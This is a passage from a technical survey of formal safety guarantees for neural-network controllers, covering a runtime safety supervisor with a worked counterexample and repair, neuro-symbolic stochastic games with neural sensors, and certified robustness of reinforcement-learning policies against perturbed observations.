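A command that passes the relation test goes on to the risk test. The supervisor estimates the probability of a violation over the whole horizon, on the assumption that it accepts this command and that the advisor takes over afterwards. The estimate is

1 - C1(k) · C2(k),

and the supervisor accepts the command if this is at most eta.

C1 deals with the steps already taken. For each of them, the supervisor computes the probability, under the adversary's worst input, that the step would land safely. It multiplies these probabilities together, with a factor (1 - δ) for each step. C2 deals with the future:

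C2(k) = (1 - δ) · (1 - max over ŵ of E[J_(H-k-1)(next abstract state)]).

J is the advisor's bound on the remaining risk, and the computer has already stored its value for every state and number of steps. The calculation of 1 - C2 is the same as the recursion for J, except that the first step uses the network's command.

The supervisor counts the risk of past steps, even though no failure has occurred in them, because eta limits the risk of the whole run as seen from the start. If the supervisor left out past risks, the network's actions could carry a risk of 0.01 at every step.

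The boat from the earlier example shows how C1 works. Suppose the horizon is ten steps, eta is 0.25, and the supervisor uses the exact recursion instead of an abstraction. The best policy has a risk of 0.216. The unverified controller is the one that corrects only half the error. Assume the boat is at 0.2 each time this controller issues a command.

| Step k | C1 | C2 | Estimated risk | Decision |
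|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.770 | 0.230 | accept |
| 1 | 0.959 | 0.789 | 0.243 | accept |
| 2 | 0.920 | 0.809 | 0.256 | reject |

The supervisor accepts the same command from the same position twice and rejects it the third time, because the first two have used up most of the allowance.

C1 can only fall. Once it drops below 1 - eta, the estimated risk exceeds eta for any command, so the supervisor rejects every command from the network until the end of the horizon. The advisor's steps also lower C1, so this can happen in a run that comes close to the edge even if the network's commands were not at fault.

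Several abstract inputs û often pass the relation test for the same command, and the supervisor uses the one with the highest estimated risk. Any of them would give a valid bound on the future risk, by the induction that justifies the recursion. Choosing the lowest estimate would therefore let the supervisor accept more commands without weakening that bound.

### A check of the theorem

According to the main theorem in both papers, this supervisor keeps the probability of a violation within eta, whatever the network commands or the adversary does. This is true for the boat because all safe positions are equally good under the best policy. A bad command can therefore do harm only by causing a violation in the next step, and C1 records exactly that harm. In most systems, a command can also do harm by leading to a state that is still safe but hard to recover from.

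The following check, which is not in either paper, uses a game with two steps and eta = 0.01. The adversary has only one input, and the game is finite, so the game can serve as its own abstraction with ε = δ = 0. The first step leads with equal probability to state A or state B, both of which are safe. From A, even the best command has a risk of 0.02. From B, the best command has no risk, but the network issues one with a risk of 0.01.

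| State after the first step | Best possible risk | Risk of the network's command | Decision | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | at least 0.02 | reject | 0.02 |
| B | 0 | 0.01 | accept | 0.01 |

The advisor alone would have a total risk of ½ × 0.02 + ½ × 0 = 0.01, so eta is achievable and the first command passes. At B, C1 is 1 because the first step could not cause a violation. C2 is 0.99 and the estimated risk is exactly 0.01, so the supervisor accepts. The total risk is ½ × 0.02 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.015, which is 1.5 times eta.

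The proof does not exclude this case. In the appendix to the preprint, Zhong and colleagues bound the true probability of safety from below by the product C1 · C2 along the worst possible history. The supervisor keeps this product at 1 - eta or above only on histories where it accepts the command, although the appendix states that it does so on every worst-case history. At A it rejects the command, and the product is at most 0.98, below the required 0.99. The case meets every condition of the theorem, so a different proof would not help, and the theorem needs either a further assumption or a different supervisor. The 2023 paper defines the supervisor in the same way, so the case applies to it too.

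Zhong and colleagues described the underlying difficulty in 2021. Calculating the exact risk of the supervised system requires knowing what the network will command later and what it would have commanded in states that the run never visited. At B, the supervisor's calculation uses only a history without any risk. It does not account for the possibility that the run could just as easily have gone to A, where the advisor needs the entire tolerance for the two branches together.

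The error can become much larger over many steps. Suppose the advisor can hold the quadrotor in place with no risk, but the network keeps issuing a command that, with probability 0.01, sends the quadrotor outwards so fast that it is bound to cross the limit one step later. Each time, C2 is 0.99 and the supervisor accepts the command. C1 stays at 1 because the quadrotor is still inside the limit right after the command, even if it can no longer stop in time. Over 600 steps, only the first 599 commands can cause a violation before the run ends, and the probability of a violation is 1 - 0.99⁵⁹⁹, or about 99.8%, although eta is 0.01.

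In the 2019 version, Zhong and colleagues choose the horizon so that the advisor's risk is at most the tolerance from every safe state, not just the starting state, which rules out both of these examples. The total risk can still exceed the tolerance, however. Suppose the first command has an immediate risk of 0.005 and otherwise leads with equal probability to a state with a best risk of 0.01 or to one with a best risk of zero. The supervisor accepts the command, and in the second of those states it lets the network add another 0.005, so the total is about 0.0125. The condition is also hard to meet for a quadrotor, because one that is close to its limit and moving outwards is in danger under any policy.

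### Bookkeeping that would repair it

The supervisor can avoid the problem by charging each command for the damage it does to the advisor's prospects, instead of the immediate risk alone. Let J be the advisor's bound on the remaining risk in the present state. Let Q = 1 - C2 be the bound if the system carries out the network's command now and follows the advisor afterwards. The command then adds Q - J to the risk. The supervisor keeps a running total of these additions and accepts a new command only if

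total of Q - J, including the new command ≤ eta - J(start).

The guarantee follows from how J changes during a run, with J set to 1 if the relation with the abstraction breaks. While the advisor is in charge, J does not rise on average from one step to the next, whatever the adversary does. When the system carries out a command from the network, the average rises by at most Q - J. At the end of the horizon, J is 1 after a violation and at least 0 otherwise, so the probability of a violation is at most the average final value of J. That average is at most eta, which is the sum of J's starting value and the largest total increase the supervisor permits.

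In the case with A and B, the advisor's starting risk is already 0.01, so the network has no allowance. The supervisor rejects the command at B, and the total risk stays at 0.01. The network that issues risky commands to the quadrotor can do so only once. For the boat, the new rule leads to the same three decisions as before.

The repair adds almost no computation at run time, because J and Q come from tables the supervisor already uses. However, it is somewhat too cautious, since it enforces the limit on every run and not just on average. If eta were 0.015 in the example with A and B, the network's command at B would be acceptable, but the new rule would still reject it, because 0.01 is more than the allowance of 0.005.

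### A random controller in simulation

We can learn little about this gap from the experiments, because neither the controllers nor the vehicle tried to exploit it. In the simulation for the 2022 preprint, Zhong and colleagues used an unverified controller that drew an acceleration at each step, uniformly at random from the permitted range of -2.5 to 2.5 m/s². The vehicle also chose its accelerations at random. The quadrotor started each run 0.2 m from the vehicle with a relative speed of 0.2 m/s on each axis.

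Without supervision, no run met the requirement on either axis. This is expected, because random accelerations add up to a growing velocity that eventually carries the quadrotor out of the zone. With supervision, all 100,000 runs met the requirement, and the supervisor accepted 70.5% of the commands on the E axis and 70.0% on the N axis. Each check took 2.4 milliseconds on average, while a new command is due only every 100 milliseconds.

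If 100% means that no run failed, the failure rate in this setting is below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. That is far better than the required 1 in 100, but the vehicle drove at random. A harder test could simulate a vehicle that follows the worst-case strategy. This would not require the strategy in closed form, because the recursion finds a worst ŵ for each abstract state and input when it takes the maximum, and the simulated vehicle could look up that ŵ and use it.

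The 70% acceptance rate also shows only that the supervisor does not interfere all the time. One random command changes the velocity by at most 0.25 m/s, and the advisor can usually correct that in time from the middle of the safe region. A random controller has no task, so the rate doesn't show whether a useful controller could still do its task under supervision.

### A trained network, in simulation and in flight

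For the 2023 paper, Zhong and colleagues trained a network to track the vehicle. They used deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method for continuous commands, and trained entirely in simulation with a vehicle that followed random paths. The network receives the positions and velocities of the quadrotor and the vehicle, and outputs a target position and velocity for the quadrotor. A simple conventional controller converts the difference between the target and actual states into an acceleration, which the supervisor checks.

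The quadrotor flew a cloverleaf path in 10,000 simulated runs and on a physical test-bed. On the test-bed, cameras around the flight area measured the positions and velocities, and a computer on the ground ran the network, the supervisor and the advisor.

| Experiment | Axis | Commands accepted | Safe with supervision | Safe without | Average time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | E | 92.75% | 100% | 100% | 3.1 ms |
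| Simulation | N | 92.40% | 100% | 100% | 3.3 ms |
| Real quadrotor | E | 2.50% | 100% | 0% | 4.2 ms |
| Real quadrotor | N | 8.00% | 100% | 0% | 3.4 ms |

In simulation the network was safe without the supervisor, but the supervisor still rejected more than 7% of its commands, or about 45 in each one-minute run. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the worst-case assumption that the vehicle could accelerate in any direction at any moment. Under that assumption, a command may be too risky even if it is harmless while the vehicle follows its clover-leaf path.

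Without supervision, the same network flew the real quadrotor out of the permitted zone. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the training simulation differed too much from the real quadrotor. The simulation contained no noise or disturbances, because they made it hard for training to converge. With supervision, the quadrotor stayed inside the zone on both axes.

Zhong and colleagues do not say how many flights they made with the real quadrotor, so the percentages for it are less precise than they look. In a single flight of 600 steps, the acceptance rates would correspond to exactly 15 and 48 commands. The preprint reports the same acceptance rates and times for the test-bed but lists the safety percentages as "N.A." The safety percentages of 100% and 0% may therefore describe one flight each. Such a flight shows that the system runs in real time on real hardware and that the advisor can compensate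 for a failing network, but it can't confirm a failure probability of 0.01.

The vehicle did not play its worst-case strategy here either. It followed a clover leaf, a fixed path that does not respond to the quadrotor, so neither the simulation nor the flight tested whether the guarantee holds against an opponent who sees the command and reacts to it.

### What the network still contributes

With acceptance rates of 2.5% and 8%, the safety advisor flew the quadrotor almost the whole time. That hardly affects the outcome here, because the safety requirement is nearly the same as the task. A quadrotor that stays within half a metre of a moving vehicle is tracking the vehicle, whichever controller is flying it. Zhong and colleagues give no figure for how closely the quadrotor tracked the vehicle, so we can't tell whether the few accepted commands improved the flight.

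Such a low rate would be a serious problem for a task that differs from the safety requirement. Suppose the task is to inspect a bridge and the safety requirement is to keep away from its pillars. An advisor in charge 97.5% of the time would keep the quadrotor away from the pillars, and the inspection would not take place. The architecture limits the harm a bad network can do, but it does not guarantee how much of the task gets done.

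Neither paper reports which test rejected the commands, so the reason for the low rate is unclear. If most commands failed the relation test, a finer abstraction or a stronger correction might help. If the quadrotor came close to its limit early in the flight, C1 may have fallen below 0.99, and the supervisor would then have rejected every later command, however safe. If that happened after a second and a half, it would explain the fifteen accepted commands, and the low rate would mostly reflect that one early approach to the limit. The repaired bookkeeping counts only the risk that the network adds, so a command as safe as the advisor's own would always pass the risk test.

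A designer could also raise eta, which gives the network more freedom but weakens the guarantee by the same amount. Improving the network is more promising. The random controller in the preprint and the trained network in the 2023 paper flew under the same abstraction and interface function, and neither of the advisor's tables depends on what the network has learned. An engineer can therefore retrain the network with realistic noise and fly again without recomputing any of these.

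## Games in which a neural network is the sensor

Cameras around the flight area gave the quadrotor's supervisor the true position and velocity at every step. A car in traffic has no such cameras and often relies on a trained network to estimate its position or predict what a pedestrian will do. A designer can add the network's errors to the adversary's input, as in the boat example, but must first prove a bound on them. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) instead puts the network itself into the game and uses its weights to work out which states produce the same reading.

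### The parts of the game

Two players, called agents, act in a continuous environment. They might be two vehicles in a car park. For each agent, a neural network maps the state of the environment to one of finitely many symbols, called percepts. A percept might be the grid cell a vehicle appears to occupy. Each agent also has a local state from a finite list, such as the parking space it is heading for. The game is "neuro-symbolic" because neural networks produce the symbols and ordinary rules process them, and "concurrent" because both agents move at the same time.

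| Basic game | Neuro-symbolic game |
|---|---|
| State x | Environment state, plus each agent's local state and percept |
| Inputs u and w from compact sets | Actions from two finite lists |
| Kernel T, often with Gaussian noise | Finitely many possible next states |
| Output function h | A trained classifier |
| Controller moves first | Both move at once |
| Probability of a violation within H steps | Expected discounted reward, without a last step |

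In each step, both agents choose an action. Their local states then change at random, the environment changes by a fixed rule, and the networks compute new percepts from the result. In the basic game, h is used only to state the requirement. Here the percepts also determine which actions are available and can change the probabilities of the next local states.

In the 2022 paper, both agents can base their decisions on the full state, so the networks affect the rules of the game but don't limit the information available to the agents. Yan and colleagues present this as a step towards the harder case in which an agent sees only its percepts.

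### How a network divides the state space

A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The states where the sum is zero form a line in two dimensions and a plane in three. On each side of this boundary, the unit's output is a linear function of the state.

The boundaries of all units in a hidden layer divide the state space into polytopes, which are regions with flat faces. Inside each polytope, the network's scores are all linear, so any two of them are equal along a flat boundary. The classifier outputs the class with the highest score, so cutting the polytopes along these boundaries leaves a single percept in each. A deeper network makes further flat cuts inside each polytope.

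Suppose the boat from the earlier example has a network with two hidden units that warns when a bank is near. Its warning score is

max(0, x - 0.4) + max(0, -x - 0.6),

and it reports "bank near" when the score exceeds 0.2. The units switch at 0.4 and -0.6, and between and beyond these points the score is linear. Solving for 0.2 in each piece shows that the warning comes on above 0.6 and below -0.8. Training has left the sensor lopsided, and the analysis works with these actual thresholds, whatever the engineer intended.

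### One step of value iteration

Each step of the game earns a reward, and a reward k steps in the future is multiplied by β^k, where the discount factor β is below 1. One agent tries to maximise the expected total and the other tries to minimise it. Value iteration starts from an estimate V with one value per region, here all zero, and improves it repeatedly. Each improvement works as follows.

1. For every pair of actions, the program traces the current regions back through the motion of the environment. This shows which states move into which region.
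2. It intersects the resulting pieces with each other and with the regions on which percepts and rewards are constant.
3. In each new piece it picks one state s and fills in a table with a row for each action a of the maximising agent and a column for each action b of its opponent. The entry is Q(a, b) = reward + β · E[V(next state)].
4. It solves this table as a matrix game and stores the result as the new value of the whole piece.

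One state per piece is enough because all states in a piece have the same rewards and move into the same regions with the same probabilities. Their tables are therefore identical, so dividing the space this way adds no error, whereas every grid in the earlier sections did. The polytopes are also easy to handle because each is described by a list of linear inequalities. Merging two lists gives the intersection, and substituting a linear motion into a polytope's inequalities gives the set of states that move into it in one step.

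The boat example shows how these cuts work with the undiscounted recursion for staying safe. Without noise, suppose the controller chooses u from -0.6, 0 and 0.6, and the current is -0.3 or 0.3. Each step then shifts the boat by 0.3 or 0.9 in either direction. Tracing the banks at -1 and 1 back through these shifts cuts the channel at -0.7, -0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. This gives five intervals, and one small table for each is enough to cover the infinitely many positions in the channel. In every table, some u keeps the boat in the channel against either current, so the value stays at 1 after any number of steps.

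The method fails with Gaussian noise, because a boat slightly closer to the bank is then slightly more likely to hit it. The value therefore differs from point to point, and the state space cannot be divided into finitely many regions of constant value. To rule this out, Yan and colleagues assume that rewards are constant on each of finitely many regions, and that the states from which the system can move into a given region also form finitely many regions.

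The matrix game in the fourth step comes from the simultaneous moves. The maximising agent looks for probabilities p(a) that solve the linear program

maximise v, subject to Σ p(a) · Q(a, b) ≥ v for every b,

with the p(a) non-negative and adding up to 1. The best policy is usually a secret random draw, as in the earlier one-step game. The paper also describes a second algorithm, policy iteration, which avoids the matrix games by letting the two agents take turns within the calculation.

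### Two vehicles and two parking spaces

In the example of Yan and colleagues, a red and a blue vehicle move in a square with sides of length 4, half a unit per step. The percepts are the cells of a 4 × 4 grid. The red vehicle's goal is to reach its chosen parking space, and the blue vehicle's goal is to crash into the red one. If the blue vehicle appears closer to that space and both are heading there, the red one switches to the other space with probability 0.5. The reward is -1,000 for a crash on the way, 1,000 for being in the parking space, and 500 if the blue vehicle is there too. The discount factor is 0.6.

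A "crash" in this model means that both vehicles appear in the same cell. Two vehicles at opposite ends of a cell count as crashed, but two that touch across a cell border do not, so a guarantee stated in percepts can be correct and still permit collisions. The model would also allow a reward based on the true positions, provided the reward is constant on each of finitely many regions.

Value iteration took 46 rounds and 3,825 seconds. For each of the red vehicle's two parking choices, the regions settled into the product of two 8 × 8 grids, one for each vehicle, giving 4,096 regions per choice and 8,192 in all. The grids become no finer because every move is half a cell long. Tracing the borders back once adds new borders halfway between the old ones, and tracing them back again only reproduces existing borders. If every round used all 8,192 regions, the program solved about 380,000 matrix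 games, at roughly 10 milliseconds each.

This run used a linear classifier, not a neural network, and its cell borders are exactly horizontal and vertical. Yan and colleagues also define a ReLU network with 10 hidden units for the same task, but its borders slope. Copies of sloping borders shifted by half a cell would rarely coincide with the originals, so the regions would be smaller and more numerous. The published time is therefore a poor guide to how long a run with a neural sensor would take.

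Coloured maps of the results show the value rising as the red vehicle nears its space. In one corner, the vehicle cannot avoid a crash on the way to its space, so the policy delays the crash because a later penalty counts for less. By contrast, under a requirement with a horizon of H steps, a violation at step 2 is as bad as one at step H.

*Finite-Horizon Equilibria for Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent its own objective, so agents can share an interest in avoiding a collision. The paper applies this model to car parking and aircraft collision avoidance and looks for equilibria, in which neither agent gains by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium is a more realistic prediction of how two ordinary pilots behave than a worst-case adversary, but it doesn't bound the harm from a pilot who deviates from it.

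### A controller that sees only percepts

In *Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2023) model a game in which the controller sees only its own local state, its percepts and its past actions. The adversary sees all of that and the environment state, but the two still move simultaneously.

The boat's sensor reports "bank near" at both banks. Suppose the boat is at 0.9 with probability q and at -0.9 otherwise. Steering left by 0.6 saves the boat at 0.9 but runs it aground at -0.9, and steering right does the reverse. Holding course fails at either bank because the adversary pushes outwards. So the best guarantee for the next step is the larger of q and 1 - q. When q = 0.5, the guarantee is 0.5, compared with 1 for a controller that sees the position. A sensor that told the two banks apart would restore the guarantee to 1.

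The probabilities q and 1 - q are the controller's belief, a distribution over the states that fit what it has seen and done so far. Calculating with beliefs becomes much harder if the adversary also has only a partial view. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a 2026 paper on how game theory and reinforcement learning correspond, explains that two such agents have no belief state, because each must predict the other's next action without having seen the history that action depends on. Each player would need beliefs about the other's beliefs, and so on. This chain stops if the adversary sees everything, because it can then reconstruct the controller's belief from the controller's observations. Assuming an all-seeing adversary is cautious, and it also simplifies the calculation.

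### Bounding the value from below and above

Beliefs form a far larger space than states, and the program can't store a value for each one. It stores plans instead. For each plan, a function α gives the reward that the plan secures from every possible state. The boat has two useful plans, with α equal to 1 at 0.9 and 0 at -0.9 for steering left, and the other way round for steering right. The value of a belief is the best average:

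V(belief) = max over α of the average of α(s) under the belief.

These functions are again constant on polytopes, so each takes up a finite amount of memory. To build a new one, a linear program chooses probabilities p(u) for the controller's next action and, for each action and new percept, a mixture of existing functions with which to continue. The new function is

α_new(s) = min over w of Σ p(u) · [ r(s, u, w) + β · E[α_next(next state)] ],

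where α_next is the mixture for u and the new percept. The minimum applies to each state separately because the adversary sees the state. The probabilities p(u) must be the same for all states in the belief, because the controller cannot tell them apart.

The number of these functions grows exponentially if the program computes all of them, so Yan and colleagues use heuristic search value iteration, which works only on selected beliefs and keeps a lower and an upper bound on the game's value. Any set of valid plans gives a lower bound. For the upper bound, the program computes values at some beliefs and interpolates between them, which is sound because the value function is convex. It then searches forward from the starting belief towards beliefs where the bounds are far apart, and tightens both bounds there. The search provably ends with a gap at the starting belief smaller than whatever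 tolerance the user chooses. The proof assumes that the game has a value, which isn't guaranteed when there are infinitely many states.

The bound that matters to a designer is the lower one, which holds even if the program stops early. In *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2024), the controller acts on this bound by solving one linear program per step. A real controller doesn't know how the adversary chooses its actions, so it can't compute its belief exactly. Instead, it updates the belief as if the adversary chose at random, which keeps the true state in the belief. The lower bound still holds if the resulting probabilities are wrong, because the linear program requires the chosen action to secure at least α(s) from every state s still in the belief, whatever the adversary does.

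### Catching an evader with a poor sense of position

In the 2023 paper's main experiment, a pursuer chases an evader in a 3 × 3 square. The pursuer's network has one hidden layer of 14 units and classifies the pursuer's position into one of nine cells. The pursuer doesn't observe the evader, but the evader knows both exact positions. Whenever both are actually in the same cell, the pursuer earns 100 and the game continues. Yan and colleagues trained a regular network, which divides the square into 48 polytopes, and a coarser one, which divides it into 50.

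| Game | β | Lower bound | Upper bound | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular network | 0.7 | 5.07 | 9.18 | 15 |
| Regular network | 0.7 | 5.28 | 6.63 | 120 |
| Regular network | 0.8 | 9.88 | 16.29 | 120 |
| Regular network | 0.9 | 22.39 | 58.91 | 120 |
| Coarse network | 0.99 | 34.97 | 35.97 | 3 |
| Two pursuers | 0.7 | 14.13 | 39.94 | 120 |

Eight times as much computing improved the lower bound by only 0.21. Each round adds functions and beliefs, which makes the next round's linear programs larger. In 2024, Yan and colleagues reported bounds of 5.07 and 6.07 for a variant of the game with one pursuer, again with a two-hour limit.

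The numbers are hard to read as probabilities. At β = 0.7, a certain capture at step 8 is worth 5.8, and one at step 9 is worth 4.0. A guarantee of 5.28 could therefore mean a likely capture around step 8 or 9, or a small chance of a much earlier one.

The coarse network was the only case solved before the time limit, because it misplaces the pursuer so badly that few regions remain within reach. In one simulation, the pursuer perceives itself in a corner cell when it is actually in a different cell. The rules forbid moves from the corner that would leave the square, so the pursuer never goes to parts of the square that it could in fact reach, and the evader hides there. The pursuer is less successful with the coarse network, but the table does not show by how much because the runs for the two networks use different discount factors.

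### From a discounted reward to eta

A second experiment is closer to a safety guarantee. A vehicle approaches a crossing at up to 30 km/h and can accelerate, brake or hold its speed. A network trained on video data uses two successive positions of a pedestrian to predict whether the pedestrian is unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The pedestrian sees everything and may cross or turn back. Each step in the crash region carries a penalty of 200.

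Yan and colleagues chose starting beliefs from which the vehicle should be able to avoid a crash. At β = 0.7, their program reached a lower bound of 620.54 after two hours, while the upper bound stayed at 666.67. These positive bounds are consistent with a crash penalty of 200 only if the program adds 200 to the reward at every step. A run without a crash would then be worth 200 / (1 - 0.7) = 666.67.

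On that reading, we can convert the result into a bound on eta. Let D be the expected number of steps in the crash region, with step k counted β^k times. The lower bound implies that D is at most (666.67 - 620.54) / 200, or 0.23. A first crash at step H or earlier adds at least β^H to D, so

P(crash within H steps) ≤ D / β^H.

This gives a bound on the crash probability of 0.33 for one step, 0.47 for two and 0.96 for four. From five steps on, the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. A larger β makes later steps count for more but slows the calculation. At β = 0.8, the lower bound after two hours is 805.92 out of 1,000, and the bound on the crash probability already exceeds 1 after one step.

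The quadrotor's requirement, an eta of 0.01 over 600 steps, is far stricter than this approach can meet. Even at β = 0.99, D would have to be below 0.000024, which means computing a value of 20,000 to within 0.005. A finite horizon without discounting would suit safety better. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) defines the one-sided game with finitely many states in a form that allows a finite horizon and no discounting, but the neural version assumes an unlimited horizon and a β below 1.

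The computed strategies often avoided a crash in simulations, where the pedestrian walked across the road instead of making worst-case moves. When the network detected the danger late, the program could not always find a safe strategy.

### What limits the size

The number of regions grows with the number of units and, much faster, with the dimension of the state. A single layer of 14 units can divide a plane into at most 106 regions and a four-dimensional space into at most 1,471. With 100 units, the maximum in four dimensions is about 4.1 million. Each round of value iteration can then divide these regions further. Yan and colleagues list operations on polytopes and the growing linear programs among the main computational burdens, and suggest merging adjacent polytopes. More actions also slow the search. The two pursuers and the evader have 64 joint actions at every state, and the bounds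 for their game were still far apart after two hours.

These networks take two or four coordinates as input, not images. For the pedestrian network, a separate step must first find the pedestrian in the video and draw a box around them, and the analysis assumes this step is perfect. To include a camera, the designer would need a model of the image that each state produces, in a form that still divides the state space into manageable polytopes.

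Retraining the sensor also means repeating the whole calculation, because the regions, unlike the Safe-visor tables, depend on the network's weights.

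## An adversary that tampers with measurements or commands

In the previous games, the neural sensors were imprecise, but the same position always produced the same reading. An attacker who fakes a satellite signal or alters a few pixels of a camera image can choose a new false reading at every step. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) models this as a state-adversarial Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process is a single-player game with random outcomes.

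Their model adds to such a process a set Z(x) for each state x, which contains the readings that the adversary may show the controller. These are usually all the points within a small distance of x. Each step then runs as follows.

1. The adversary sees the true state x and picks a reading z from Z(x).
2. The controller sees only z and issues the command u = π(z), where π is its policy.
3. Chance draws the next state from T(· | x, u), which depends on the true state.

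A false reading z does harm only when it leads the controller to choose a command that suits z better than the true state x. The model is useful only if Z(x), the set of readings the adversary can show in state x, is small, because an adversary that could show any reading in any state would leave the controller with no information.

### Checking a fixed controller

Suppose training is over and π no longer changes. Each reading then leads to a known command, so the adversary in effect picks a command from those that π issues somewhere in Z(x). The reading takes the place of the input w, except that the permitted set now depends on the state. For a safe x, the verification recursion becomes

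V_(n+1)(x) = min over z in Z(x) of E[V_n(next state)], with u = π(z).

Zhang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for discounted rewards, that finding the most damaging attacker against a fixed policy is an ordinary one-player problem. The set Z(x) of readings the attacker may choose depends on the state, so their proof allows any reading but penalizes those outside Z(x) so heavily that an optimal attacker never uses them. They consider only attackers that respond to the current state. If the policy has no memory, the earlier argument about adversaries with memory also applies, so an attacker gains nothing by using past observations.

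In the boat example, suppose there is no current, but an attacker can shift the measured position by an error e of up to 0.2. The controller u = -z then gives

x(k+1) = x(k) - (x(k) + e(k)) + noise = -e(k) + noise.

The error has the same effect as the current, so the probability of staying safe for ten steps is again 0.78. If the attacker also controls the current, the two pushes add up to 0.4 and the probability drops to about 0.50, as before.

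A controller that reacts L times as strongly, u = -Lz, turns the error into a push of 0.2L. With L = 2, a boat in the middle of the channel stays safe for one step with probability 0.933 instead of 0.976. With L = ½ the probability rises to 0.985, but this controller corrects too little near the banks, and from x = 1 the probability is only 0.841. For a neural network, L is the largest ratio between a change in the command and the change in the reading that causes it, and ordinary training does nothing to keep it small. If the network chooses from a short list of commands, no finite L exists, because at some readings an arbitrarily small error switches the command.

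### Designing a controller against false readings

This reduction does not work for synthesis. The basic recursion picks the best u for each state x separately, which assumes that the controller knows x. If the adversary picked z after that choice, z would have no effect, and the recursion would give the boat 0.988 per step, as if nobody were tampering with the sensor.

The real controller must use the same command in all states that can produce the same reading, so a command that helps in one state can make another less safe. Suppose the boat's controller issues u = 0 whenever the reading is within 0.2 of the middle, and u = -z otherwise. A boat in the middle gets u = 0 whatever reading the attacker shows, and its next step is safe with probability 0.988 instead of 0.976. But a boat at 0.4 that appears to be at 0.2 also gets u = 0, and its next step is safe with probability only 0.933.

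Zhang and colleagues prove that such conflicts can mean that no best policy exists. Their example has three states and two commands, stay and move. Moving leads from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3 and from S3 back to S1. A step earns a reward of 1 if the system leaves S1 or stays in S2 or S3, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so a policy that earns the reward at every step has a value of 100. The attacker may show any of the three states in place of the true one. The table gives the value of several policies under the worst attack. The last two rows are not in the paper but follow from the same rules.

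| Policy | Starting in S1 | Starting in S2 | Starting in S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave S1, stay in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a fair coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Stay with probability 0.95 | 59.3 | 70.3 | 65.3 |

The policy in the first row would be worth 100 without an attacker but is worth nothing under attack, because the attacker shows S2 when the system is in S1, and S1 when it is in S2 or S3. The other policies in the table ignore the reading, so the attacker cannot affect them. A policy is worth 100 from S2 only if it stays there whatever reading it sees, but it then earns nothing from S1, where a fair coin earns 50. No policy is therefore best from all three states. The controller may also need to randomise, unlike in the controller-first game, where deterministic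 policies were enough. In this example, none of the eight deterministic policies does as well as the fair coin from every state.

A safety guarantee with a given eta requires only a policy that is good enough from the worst starting state. It need not be the best policy from every state. Judged by the worst starting state, staying with probability 0.9 is the best policy in the table. Such a policy is hard to find because backward recursion relies on a single policy being best from every state.

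The theorem covers policies that use only the current reading, and a controller that remembers earlier readings may do better. In *Secure Control for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, a doctoral thesis at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, Niu (2022) tested controllers with limited memory in a grid world they could only partially observe. Out of 100 runs, the number that reached the target rose when the controller had more memory and fell when the adversary had more.

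### Training against an attacker proves nothing about other attackers

Finding the worst attack on a fixed policy is a one-player problem, so an engineer can train an attacker by reinforcement learning. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training the attacker and training the policy. This can make a policy much more robust, but the failure of one attack doesn't show that others will fail. If an attack lowers the probability of staying safe to 0.9, the worst case is 0.9 or lower. A designer who has to meet a required safety probability eta needs a lower bound, a probability that no permitted attack can push the policy below.

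Tests on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, show how much the measured robustness depends on the attack. Zhang and colleagues measured the following average rewards for an ordinary trained policy, using the same limit on the error for every attack.

| Attack | Average reward |
|---|---|
| None | 3,168 |
| Random errors | 2,915 |
| Errors guided by the value estimates from training | 1,799 |
| Errors that change the command as much as possible | 1,505 |
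| Errors guided by a separately trained value estimate | 779 |
| The last two combined | 734 |

An engineer who had tested this policy only against random errors would have called it robust. Training against a simulated attacker can also fail. In the video game Pong, an agent that had faced attacks in half of its training frames still lost every point when an attacker could change each pixel by 1/255 of its range.

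Zhang and colleagues had more success by adding a penalty during training whenever nearby readings led to different commands. In one version, the Pong agent won every point under the same attack. Their certification method checks whether any permitted error could change a given action. It could not certify any of this agent's actions, so it does not prove the agent's robustness, which may still be high.

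They justify the penalty with a theorem that bounds how much value a policy can lose under attack. The bound is the largest change in the policy's action probabilities between a state and a permitted reading, multiplied by

2 · [1 + β / (1 - β)²] · (largest reward in one step),

where β is the discount factor. With β = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, this factor is 19,802, while the total value can never exceed 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the attacker can change the action probabilities by less than about half a percentage point. The theorem gives a good reason to train for smooth behaviour, but it rarely yields a usable guarantee.

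### Policy smoothing

A method by Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, certifies a trained policy without analysing its network. The controller adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before passing it to the network. The attacker can adapt, because it knows all earlier states, readings, noise values and commands when it chooses its next error e(k). But it has a single budget B for the whole run:

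√(‖e(0)‖² + ‖e(1)‖² + …) ≤ B.

It can therefore save its budget for a critical moment, such as when the ball in Pong approaches the paddle. If the smoothed policy succeeds with probability p when nobody attacks, then against every such attacker

P(success) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) - B/σ).

Here Φ(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Success can be any event, including staying safe for H steps, so given the violation probability without an attacker, the formula gives an eta that holds against all attackers within the budget.

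| Violation probability without attack | Certified eta, B = 0.5σ | Certified eta, B = σ | Certified eta, B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.092 | 0.37 |
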